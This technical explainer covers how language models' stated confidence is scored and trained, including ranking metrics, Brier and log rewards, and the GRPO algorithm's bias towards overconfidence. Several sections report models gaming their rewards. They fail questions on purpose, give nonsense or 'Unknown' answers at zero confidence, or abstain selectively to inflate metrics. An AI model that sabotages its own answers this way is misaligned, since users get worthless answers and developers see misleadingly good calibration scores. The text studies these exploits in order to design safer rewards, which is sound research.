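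A model can also exploit AUROC by abstaining if the evaluator calculates it only over the questions the model chose to answer. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, prove that a yes/no classifier can raise this figure by abstaining on cases whose scores fall in a middle band. They recommend doing so in fields such as credit scoring, where the purpose is to rank cases. In selective answering, however, the same incentive can reward a model for answering questions it will probably get wrong. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on a third of its questions, 50% on another third and 10% on the rest. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Declining the last third would raise its accuracy from 50% to 70% but lower its AUROC to 0.74. Declining the middle third instead would leave accuracy at 50% and raise AUROC to 0.90.

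### The weight of a confident error

AURC avoids these rewards for deliberate failure, but it gives too much weight to errors on the most confident answers. Such an error stays in the kept set at every level of coverage, and it makes up a large share of that set when the set is small. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) expresses AURC as a weighted error rate, in which each error has weight −ln(1 − z), where z is the share of answers with lower or equal confidence. The average weight is 1, but the weight grows without limit as z approaches 1. With 100 answers, an error on the most confident one adds about as much to AURC as errors on the 30 least confident ones combined.

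*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) objects that this makes AURC inconsistent. A system can get a better AURC while being less accurate and ranking its answers less well. Two systems with ten answers each illustrate the problem (R is right, W is wrong, and the most confident answer comes first).

| | System A: W RRRRRRRR W | System B: RRR WWW RRRR |
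|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.165 |

The last row is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk divides the number of errors among the kept answers by the number of all answers, kept or not. It measures how often a question leads to an error that the system lets through. The area is the average of this figure over all levels of coverage:

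AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²,

where acc is accuracy.

The formula can be derived by treating AUGRC as the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, the first is wrong and has higher confidence than the second, which sets the cut-off. The first is wrong and the second right with probability acc × (1 − acc), and in that case the first has higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC. Both are wrong with probability (1 − acc)², and in that case the first has higher confidence half the time. Multiplying the probabilities in each case and adding the two results gives the formula.

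For the model that failed 20 questions on purpose, AUGRC rises from 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.152 to 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.228, so the exploit makes its score worse. AURC and AUGRC both add up errors with weights that depend only on rank, so changing a right answer to a wrong one at the same rank always increases the loss. AUGRC also gives the honest order a better score in Byrne's example, with an expected loss of 0.270 against 0.277 for the false order. But like the other two metrics, it doesn't change when a model distorts its confidences without changing their order, so a model that reports confidences of 0.98 and 0.99 still ties with an honest one.

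Traub and colleagues compared AURC and AUGRC on six image datasets, using 13 methods for scoring a classifier's confidence. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and its confidence scores better separated right answers from wrong ones, yet it came eighth under AURC and the other came fifth. Under AUGRC, they came third and seventh. A few highly confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images caused most of the difference. Tests for language models, such as SimpleQA, also have faulty labels, and a good model may well be confident in right answers that those labels mark as wrong.

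A good AUGRC can hide poor ranking when a model is accurate. A model with 90% accuracy and random confidence scores 0.050, close to the 0.045 of a model with 70% accuracy and a perfect ranking. If a user kept only the most confident half of each model's answers, the error rate would be 10% for the first model and zero for the second. AURC separates the two models more clearly, at 0.10 and 0.05. AUGRC is the safer choice for comparing whole systems, but a user who knows what coverage they need is better served by the error rate at that coverage. Language-model researchers have begun to report AUGRC. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), for example, reports it alongside an accuracy-based counterpart of AURC.

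### Training a model on AURC

Luo and colleagues turn AURC into a reward for reinforcement learning. They sample 32 answers to each of 48 questions, pool all 1,536, and rank them by stated confidence. They reward a right answer with the AURC weight for its rank and penalize a wrong answer by the same amount. Plain AURC would only penalize errors, so a right answer would get the same reward whether its stated confidence was high or low.

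With the other ranks held fixed, an answer with probability p of being right and weight w has an expected reward of (2p − 1)w. The weight rises with rank, from less than 0.001 at the bottom of the pool to 7.9 at the top. The model therefore gains by reporting more confidence in any answer that is more likely right than wrong, and less confidence in any other answer, as it does under the absolute error. For this reason, Tan and colleagues class the reward as not proper. But the answers can't all move to the top. Over the whole pool, the expected total is highest when the ranking follows the true probabilities, so the reward favours an honest order but gives the model no reason to report honest confidence values.

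The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fit that description. The table shows averages over two versions of HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. Luo and colleagues trained the models on the version that sometimes leaves out necessary passages. The middle row shows results for the reward of Damani and colleagues, which adds a Brier term to correctness.

| Training reward | AURC | ECE | Accuracy of the surest 10% |
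|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| AURC-based | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% |

The AURC reward produced the best ranking, but its calibration error was nearly five times that of the Brier reward. To compare the models on equal terms, Luo and colleagues looked at questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. The AURC-trained model's average stated confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones. The Brier-trained model's averages were much closer together, at 0.45 and 0.39. On the medical questions, meeting the 75% target required a cut-off at a stated confidence of 1. The model's answers at that confidence were right 78.9% of the time, but they made up only 3% of the test, or about 38 questions.

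The ranking advantage was smaller in a repeat with five random seeds and slightly more varied sampling, where AURC was 0.478 for the AURC reward and 0.509 for the Brier reward. The advantage also varied by subject, and after training on mathematics, the Brier-trained model had the better AURC on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

A model that reported its true chances of being correct would also rank its answers as well as its knowledge allowed. Training with the strictly proper term led to a worse ranking, so it evidently did not get the model to that point. Luo and colleagues have evidence that the models' stated confidence left out information they had. When the confidence score was the agreement among eight sampled answers, the model trained only on correctness reached an AURC of 0.37, better than any of the three models achieved with stated confidence. However, sampling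 eight answers takes eight times as much compute.

In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) argue that grading each answer separately is a problem because it pushes confidence towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. On average, the Brier term pushes confidence towards p, but the individual pushes are noisy. Their alternative, CARE, pools answers to different questions and finds the confidence cut-off that would keep the error rate within each of several limits. It rewards right answers for being above each cut-off and wrong answers for being below it, with larger rewards for answers further from the cut-off. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rewards correct ranking, but among alternative answers to the same question.

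When its cut-offs are held fixed, CARE's main reward favours reports of 0 or 1, as the absolute error does. CARE counteracts this with two further rewards, one for using neglected parts of the scale and one for stating values that few other answers share. Neither depends on whether the answer is right, so a model that was 95% sure of every answer would get more from them by stating 0.2 for some. Spreading the values out helps to preserve fine distinctions, but it makes the numbers resemble ranks more than probabilities.

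CARE ranked answers well. On three sets of mathematics problems, a user who accepted at most 5% errors could keep 42.4% of its answers, compared with 0.8% under the Brier reward, with the same overall accuracy. This share, called coverage, can be misleading for models that repeat a few confidence values, because a cut-off can't separate answers with the same value. If more than 5% of the answers sharing the top value are wrong, coverage may be zero even when the ranking is fairly good overall. AURC, which is less sensitive to this problem, improved from 0.193 to 0.125.

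Rodriguez and Rohrbach also retrained a model with Luo and colleagues' reward and got an AURC of 0.217, worse than the Brier reward's 0.193. Luo and colleagues had found a small advantage for their reward on the same three datasets, 0.24 against 0.26. It is therefore unclear whether training on AURC itself is better than training on another reward for ranking.

Developers can also change how much weight AURC gives each case. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) argue that AURC gives enormous weight to highly confident cases, even though the order among them often means little. Their loss for training classifiers stops increasing the weight once confidence passes a chosen level, which concentrates training on uncertain cases. They report calibration as good as or better than that of most existing calibration losses.

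For a model already trained on ranking, a developer can restore meaningful probabilities by fitting an increasing curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on held-out questions. The curve preserves the ranking but may not carry over to other subjects. After training on HotpotQA, Luo and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.11 on grade-school mathematics and 0.50 on SimpleQA, so a curve fitted to one would probably be badly wrong for the other.

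## Training language models on their stated confidence

A developer who needs usable probabilities, not just a good ranking, can reward the stated confidence itself with a strictly proper score. But unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect whether it rains, a language model writes both the confidence and the answer it refers to. It can therefore make sure that the answer is wrong.

Suppose a model's only reward is the negative Brier score, which has a maximum of 0. If the model is 90% sure of its best answer and reports that confidence, its expected reward is −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09. If it answers "banana" with a confidence of 0, its reward is 0. The nonsense answer therefore has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the model has any doubt. The stated confidence is accurate in both cases, since "banana" has no chance of being right. The answer itself is dishonest, because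 the model gives it in place of one it considers more likely to be right.

### Forecasts that influence their outcomes

The usual proof that the Brier score rewards honesty treats the probability p as fixed. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies forecasts that can change p. Suppose a central bank publishes a probability q of a bank run, and publishing it makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 40% matches the chance it produces, and its expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the bank forecasts 0% instead, the chance of a run falls to 20% and the expected loss falls to 0.20. The bank gets its best score with a forecast it knows to be wrong, because calming savers makes the outcome easier to predict.

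Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a forecast has only limited influence on a yes/no event, a scorer can design a scoring rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close as desired to one that equals the event's probability once that forecast is made. They also show that no rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

That repair would not stop a language model from answering "banana" with a confidence of 0. If the answer is certain to be wrong, that confidence already matches how often the answer is right, as does a confidence of 0.9 in an answer that is right 90% of the time. The developer has to give the model an incentive to prefer the answer that is usually right.

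### How much a correct answer must be worth

The obvious reason is a reward for being right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the Brier loss has a weight of k. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct then expects

p − kp(1 − p).

With k = 1 this simplifies to p², which rises from 0 to 1 as p does, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it and reporting 30% confidence earns −0.12 on average, while answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

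The slope of the expected reward is 1 − k + 2kp. It is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k, so the expected reward rises with p over the whole range only if k is at most 1. Doubling the weight on calibration from k = 1 to k = 2 gives the same result as doubling the k = 1 reward and subtracting one point for every correct answer, which in effect penalizes the model for being right.

Adding the log score while still giving one point for a correct answer creates a stronger incentive to give up. The expected reward becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p below about 0.648.

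| Chance that the best answer is right | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| "Unknown", confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition on the reward for correctness. It must be at least as large as the most by which the scoring rule's loss for a right answer can exceed its loss for a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Under the Brier score, the difference at confidence q is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. Under the log score, the difference grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite reward is large enough.

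Tan and colleagues extend the condition to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer can depend on the stated confidence. A proper reward gives the model no reason to fail on purpose if, at a confidence of 0, the reward for a right answer is at least as high as the reward for a wrong one. This follows from the convex curve described in the first section, which shows an honest forecaster's expected reward at each belief. The slope of that curve at a confidence c is the reward for a right answer at c minus the reward for a wrong one. Because the curve is convex, its slope never falls, so it is enough to check that the slope at zero is not negative. With k = 1, both rewards at zero confidence are 0, so the condition is just met. With k = 2, the reward is −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the condition fails.

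A model can exploit a reward that fails this test even if none of its candidate answers has a convenient probability of being right. Under k = 2, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns −0.08 on average if the model states that chance honestly, while an answer with a 30% chance earns −0.12. A model with a 30% answer can therefore raise its average reward to −0.08 by giving that answer a third of the time, writing gibberish otherwise, and always stating 10% confidence.

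Developers can still use the log score if they rule out extreme confidence values. In experiments, Tan and colleagues converted whole numbers from 0 to 100 into probabilities, the lowest of which was 1/202. With a weight of about 0.19 on the log score, the model could not gain by giving up at any allowed value. They point out that Shuford, Albert and Massengill had described a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" for examinations in 1966.

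### Results of training with the Brier term

Damani and colleagues call the k = 1 reward RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". They prove that, for any answer, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true chance that the answer is right, and that when confidence is stated this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight passages. A third of the questions came with both passages needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. The table compares this model with one trained only for correctness, and with a version in which a second model of the same size, trained as a classifier, supplied the confidence for the correctness-trained model's answers.

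| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changed (72.9% against 72.7%).

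A model can get a low ECE by stating the same confidence every time. This model instead used the whole scale, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8, and its AUROC also rose. The model trained only for correctness stated a confidence above 0.9 for nearly all its answers. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, one of the other tests, only because about 90% of its answers there happened to be right.

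The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLCR model to skip the written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The gains were smaller on unfamiliar subjects, where the average ECE was still high at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also sampled several responses per question and added up the model's confidence across the different answers. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but were often higher on unfamiliar questions, so the model was too confident in answers that contradicted each other.

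### Models that learned to fail

Damani and colleagues also tested the Brier score without a reward for correctness. They started from the model already trained for correctness, which got 63% of HotpotQA questions right. After further training on the Brier score, it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy was zero, and so were its Brier loss and its ECE.

A small guessing game tested the log score. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was never right. When the reward combined correctness with the log score, the model learned to answer "−1" with a confidence of 0 almost every time. When the Brier score replaced the log score, the model made real predictions, got 34.4% of them right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

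The same log reward did no obvious harm on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. However, the test questions came with both necessary passages, so a model that had learned to give up only when passages were missing could still have scored well.

Tan and colleagues looked for that kind of selective failure. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family, on their own version of HotpotQA with missing passages, and measured its accuracy separately for each group of questions.

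| Training reward | Both passages present | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and log score, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier or log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

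The results match the algebra closely. Accuracy was almost unchanged under the Brier reward with a weight of 1 and the log reward with a weight of 0.19. With k = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth when both passages were present and by more than half when both were missing. The log reward, which favors giving up even at higher values of p, reduced accuracy more in every group.

A developer who looked mainly at confidence metrics would have chosen the worst of these models. The next table covers the whole test set. Its AUGRC values, where lower is better, are calculated from the published accuracy and AUROC using the formula in the section on ranking metrics.

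| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier loss | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.9% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 41.7% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 28.6% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | 9.5% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

ECE, Brier loss and AUROC all improve as the model deliberately fails more questions, because those failures are easy to predict. Only accuracy and AUGRC show the damage. Even accuracy could mislead a developer who compared the k = 2 model only with its starting point, because accuracy rose slightly during training, from 27.9% to 28.6%. A model trained on a safer reward scored 13 points higher.

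A larger model, Qwen3-4B, failed in the same way. Tan and colleagues used another language model to count how often Qwen3-4B declined to answer. When both passages were missing, Qwen3-4B declined 6% of the time after training for correctness, 53% after training with k = 2, and 66% after training with the log reward.

### When the incentive did no harm

Models don't always learn to fail when failure is rewarded. On the original HotpotQA, with no passages missing, Qwen2.5-3B answered 65.7% of questions correctly after training for correctness, 65.1% with k = 2 and 64.7% with the log reward. Most of the questions were easy enough that giving up would have increased the reward little or not at all.

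The results in mathematics are harder to explain. On DeepMath, a set of difficult problems, the k = 2 and log rewards both reduced the same model's accuracy to zero. On BigMath, a more mixed set, k = 2 did not visibly lower accuracy. Even on the hardest third of the problems, accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% after training for correctness. Yet a model with a 32% chance of being right should earn more reward by giving up.

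One possible reason is that the model could barely predict which DeepMath problems it could solve. After training for correctness, it solved 53% of the problems labelled easy, 39% of the medium ones and 42% of the hard ones. If every problem looks like one with a 42% chance, giving up scores better on average than answering under either reward, so the model would give up on all of them. That doesn't explain why it kept trying to solve the hard BigMath problems. Perhaps it rarely wrote "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 during training, and so never learned how well that response scored. Tan and colleagues leave when the exploit appears to future work, and Damani and colleagues suspect that it depends on the data and model size.

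Qwen3-4B had its highest DeepMath accuracy, 79%, when trained with the log reward, and it declined to answer fewer than 1% of the problems. This is only weak evidence that the reward is harmless, because several of the other runs, including the one trained for correctness, produced many badly formatted responses, which lowered their accuracy.

### From many thresholds to one score

RLCR is closely related to test rubrics that give partial credit for abstaining. Suppose that at threshold t, a right answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. The first section described a program that answers at every threshold up to the stated confidence and abstains above it, and its total reward was half the RLCR reward. This rubric scores each outcome t higher than the one in the first section, which adds 1/2 when averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The program's average score is therefore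 (1 + RLCR reward)/2, so training on either gives the model the same incentives.

This also explains why RLCR does not reward deliberate failure. At each threshold, abstaining gets the same score whatever answer the model has written, and answering gets a higher score if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Replacing a right answer with a wrong one therefore can't raise the score at any threshold.

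Damani and colleagues tested a single threshold by training a model with rewards of 1 for right answers, 0.5 for abstentions and 0 for wrong answers. The model matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, at 62.1%. But when they told it not to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. In training, it had only needed to judge whether its chance of being right was above one half.

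The thresholds don't have to count equally. Tan and colleagues use an equivalent rubric in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). They prove that, subject to technical conditions, averaging this score over thresholds with any non-negative weights gives a proper reward with no incentive to fail. Conversely, every such reward is a weighted average of this kind plus constants that favour right answers at least as much as wrong ones. On this scale, RLCR gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so it puts more weight on users who accept risky answers than on those who need near-certainty.

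### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence

If every threshold on that scale has the same weight, the reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid. Like RLCR, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. Under RLCR, the reduction is 0.04 in both cases.

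If training always found the best report, the difference wouldn't matter, because both rewards are highest on average when the model states 70%. But training stops before that point, so the model is more likely to end up on the side with the smaller penalty. Tan and colleagues built a series of rewards that differ in how far they lean towards overconfidence. All are strictly proper except the one at the end of the series, which rewards only correctness. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 percentage points after training with the correctness reward, 18 points with the strictly proper reward that leaned furthest towards overconfidence, 2 points with RLCR and less than 1 point with the hybrid.

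The lean may explain only part of that pattern. The reward that left an excess of 18 points penalizes a model by just 0.004 for stating 90% when the true chance is 70%, and by 0.006 for stating 50%. With penalties this small, training may have corrected the model's original overconfidence slowly. The next section describes a training algorithm that can make a model overconfident even under a proper reward.

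### Safe rewards that give little reason to try

RLCR never rewards failure, but it gives a model little incentive to attempt hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right, reported with 5% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.05², or 0.0025, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Training for correctness alone would give the same answer an expected reward of 0.05, twenty times as much. The noise of training can easily hide a difference as small as 0.0025.

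Some of the results fit this account. When both passages were missing, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 27% of the time before training. Training for correctness cut that to 6%, while RLCR cut it only to 25%. The RLCR model was also right slightly less often on those questions (18.9% against 21.3%). Some users would prefer the model that declines more often, since it makes up fewer answers.

The hybrid gives even less reward than RLCR for a small chance of being right, about half as much. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B got only 26% of the problems right with the hybrid, compared with 41% under RLCR and 42% after training for correctness. Tan and colleagues say their safe rewards lead to largely similar accuracy to training for correctness, which is true of most of their runs but not this one. Their theorem rules out a gain from failing, but it doesn't guarantee that the gain from trying is large enough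 to guide training.

A developer can strengthen the incentive by lowering k. With k = 0.5, an honest answer with a 5% chance of being correct earns 0.026, ten times as much as under RLCR. But lowering k also weakens the push towards calibration, since misstating the confidence by 20 points then reduces the expected reward by 0.02 instead of 0.04.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) made a change of this kind in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, which extends RLCR to several answers per question. The model lists K answers, each with its own confidence. Each right answer earns a full point, but the Brier losses are averaged over the list, so each answer's loss has a weight of 1/K. With three answers, that is one third, well within the safe range. On HotpotQA questions with missing passages, sets of three contained an average of 0.27 right answers, compared with 0.22 for three separate responses sampled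 from a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

The new reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it gives the model no reason to put its best answer first. In tests on medical diagnosis, the model's top answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained to give one answer. Puri and colleagues still use the first answer as the model's preferred one, because they found that models usually list the most likely answer first.

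### Paying a model to abstain

A developer may want the model to give up when its chance of being right, p, is too low. Tan and colleagues propose making a safe reward unsafe below a chosen threshold by subtracting one constant from the reward for right answers and another from the reward for wrong ones. For RLCR with a threshold of 0.5, the expected honest reward becomes (p − 0.5)², which falls as p rises to 0.5 and increases after that.

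Even on the rising part of the curve, a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose than by trying to be right. An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.04, while a deliberately wrong one with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0.25. Only an answer that is certain to be right earns as much. The theorem behind the proposal doesn't rule out this exploit, because it compares each answer with slightly better or worse ones above the threshold, not with a jump straight to zero.

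A safer option is to leave RLCR unchanged and add a fixed reward for explicitly abstaining. An honest answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p², so a reward of t² makes abstaining the better choice exactly when p is below the threshold t. For a threshold of 0.5, the reward is 0.25. A deliberately wrong answer still gets 0, so the model must say it is abstaining to get the reward.

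### Keeping the reward away from the answer

Developers can also avoid the exploit without rewarding correctness, by preventing the confidence score from influencing the answer. *Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses a log score with extreme confidence values clipped. Applied to a whole response, this reward would encourage the model to write nonsense. But according to Damani and colleagues, the same research group showed that applying the reward only to the words that analyse and state the confidence can protect accuracy. Training then doesn't make a wrong answer more likely just because the confidence stated after it scored well.

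Damani and colleagues tried this with the Brier score on the model they had already trained for correctness. When the reward applied to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero. When it applied only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08. RLCR was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03, and much better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.53. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers may help each other. The separation is also incomplete, because the same network produces both parts of the response, so a change to one can affect the other.

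*ConfTuner* separates confidence training from answer training more completely. It fine-tunes the model to state its confidence in existing answers, using a version of the Brier score for a fixed list of confidence values. Because the answers are fixed, the model cannot improve its score by choosing a worse one. But the method does not improve the answers, and a model that later learns to solve more problems will need its confidence adjusted again.

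The exploit can also be subtler in long responses. Tan and colleagues describe a method that attaches a confidence to every sentence and scores it with the log score, based on whether the sentence is true. A model that chooses its own sentences could score well by writing only what is obviously true, unless another reward favours informative sentences.

Training a model to forecast real events largely avoids the problem. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues train a language model on prediction-market questions whose outcomes later become known. Each question fixes the event, so the model can't replace it with one that is sure not to happen. A strictly proper score is therefore enough, without any reward for correctness.

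That protection lasts only while the forecasts don't affect the events. A model answering archived questions can't change what happened, but one whose published forecasts move markets or prompt officials to act is like the central bank in the earlier example. The Brier score can then reward it for stating whichever forecast makes the outcome more predictable.

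## A training algorithm that makes a proper reward overconfident

A strictly proper reward encourages honest reports only if the training algorithm maximizes the average reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models to reason, can fail to do this when outcomes are random, and can push a model's forecasts towards 0 or 1 even when the reward is the log score or the Brier score.

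The AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, typically between four and a few dozen.
2. A program gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far apart they are.

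The final number is the response's "advantage". Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The bias comes from the division. Subtracting the average shrinks the expected update, by a quarter in a group of four, but does not change which reports training favours.

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, dividing by the standard deviation seems harmless because it multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, which leaves their signs unchanged. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the standard deviation as a measure of how much the sampled answers disagree. Dividing by it gives more weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*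 (2026), a small model trained on school mathematics reached 52.6% accuracy with the standard algorithm. Two runs of a variant without the division, which also treated response length differently, reached 52.9% and 54.4%. The variant's average gain was smaller than the difference between its two runs.

### Forecasting random events

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested GRPO on events that the model could not predict with certainty, using the log score of the stated probability as the reward.

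The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model learned which of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, to state for each category. In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell's activity. The outcomes came from laboratory experiments, and the test used genes whose suppression the model had not seen in training.

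They compared GRPO with two algorithms that do not divide by the group's standard deviation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial | AUROC, artificial | Accuracy, artificial | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
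|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial questions, GRPO moved every forecast to 1% when the category's true rate was below 50% and to 99% when it was above. If true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, those above 50% average 75%, so forecasts of 99% are about 24 points too high, which explains the size of the calibration error.

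A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the fault, since 0.99 and 0.75 are both above one half. AUROC fell, because a model that outputs only two values cannot rank a 90% category above a 60% one. The log score on held-out questions also revealed the problem. In the gene experiment, it began to worsen early in the GRPO run, and Bereket and Leskovec deliberately kept training to see where the forecasts would settle.

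They also ruled out clipping as the cause of the overconfidence. GRPO and PPO usually limit, or "clip", how much a batch of responses can change the model, which introduces its own bias. But even very tight clipping made almost no difference to calibration.

### Why the division favours extreme forecasts

An event happens only once, so the algorithm scores all the forecasts in a group against the same outcome. The standard deviation of their rewards depends on that outcome.

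Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. In a group of forecasts, half are 0.7 and half are 0.8. The table shows the advantage of the 0.8 forecasts. The honest 0.7 forecasts get the same numbers with opposite signs.

| Calculation | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Expected advantage of stating 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, average subtracted | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
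| Log score, average subtracted | +0.067 | −0.203 | −0.014 |
| Either score, also divided | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Before the division, an exaggerated forecast loses three times as much reward when the event doesn't happen as it gains when the event happens. The larger loss outweighs the higher chance of a gain, so training favours 0.7. After the division, the gain and the loss are the same size and the event usually happens, so training favours the exaggerated forecast.

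Once most forecasts are 0.8, the model may occasionally state 0.9. The Brier score penalizes this step more heavily than the last, with an expected advantage of −0.015 in an evenly split group. But after the division, the expected advantage of the higher forecast is again +0.40. The same happens at 0.95 and 0.99, so the forecasts can keep rising until they reach the highest value available.

With two forecasts in a group, this reversal happens under any score that rewards higher forecasts when the event happens and lower ones when it does not. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so the higher forecast beats the lower one whenever the event happens, however large the penalty for a confident error.

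For larger groups, let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation if it does not. Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected advantage of a forecast q is approximately

p(S(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(S(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀,

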